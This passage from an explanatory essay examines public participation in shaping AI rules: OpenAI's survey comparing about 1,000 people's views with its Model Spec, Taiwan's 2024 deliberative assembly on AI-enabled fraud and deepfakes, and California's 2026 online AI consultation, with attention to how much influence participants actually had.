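Participants also could influence only how a chatbot answers. For example, the organisers removed the proposal that AI should report illegal activity because the model couldn't do so. A participant who thought that no chatbot should replace a teacher couldn't have used this process to prevent it either.

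### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

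Participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Their agreement with the rules themselves may be lower, because training on human preference data could have brought the AI's rankings closer to their own. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

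In both cases, the public wanted looser guardrails than the company did, so public participation won't necessarily lead to more restrictions. But participants judged one answer at a time. A single tailored leaflet looks harmless, and no one in the study was asked to consider the effect of ten million. OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh such trade-offs and that it never asked them whether its final proposals reflected what they meant.

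OpenAI also decided what to do with the results, and says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. They give people a voice but fall well short of giving them control, because the company can decline their advice.

### Public deliberation in Taiwan and California

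In March 2024, Taiwan's government asked citizens how large online platforms should use AI against false information and deepfakes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random, received 1,760 valid responses and selected people to match the population by age, gender and region. After receiving reading material and a chance to question experts, 447 people met online in 44 small groups. Since fewer than 1% of those contacted responded, the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

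They disagreed about how far platforms should regulate themselves. Their proposals included strict standards, heavy fines and suspending AI systems that spread false information, pending review and improvement. The ministry linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law, which would require online advertising platforms to keep out fraudulent advertisements and disclose deepfakes of people. Later rules required platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements quickly and verify advertisers' identities, according to *Taiwan*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

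Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says that more than 85% of the participants were happy with the final proposals and the rest could live with them. In Tang's account, the proposals became law within about two months, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, according to official sources.

This is the clearest case of public deliberation leading to binding guardrails, though the assembly may be only partly responsible. The ministry itself says the results correspond to a draft the cabinet had recently proposed, so some of these rules might have passed anyway. The figures also don't separate the law's effect from that of other measures against fraud. Scam advertising in general continues, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs says TikTok removed 45,063 scam advertisements between late 2025 and early 2026 after authorities reported them.

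Taiwan's assembly dealt with misuse, which platforms can reduce by checking advertisers and removing advertisements. An assembly on AI teachers would have to consider school budgets, teachers' contracts and what children need from adults, and a law covering all of those is much harder to write than one on advertising platforms.

In May 2026, California tried a broader consultation by opening an online programme on AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Participants chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of Californians in general.

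It is too early to say what the consultation has changed. The governor announced the report on 13 October, two weeks after signing the new laws on AI at work, so the published report can't have prompted them. The state says the recommendations will help guide its policy. Residents will find that hard to check unless the state publishes which recommendations it rejected and why, as OpenAI did for some of its participants' proposals.
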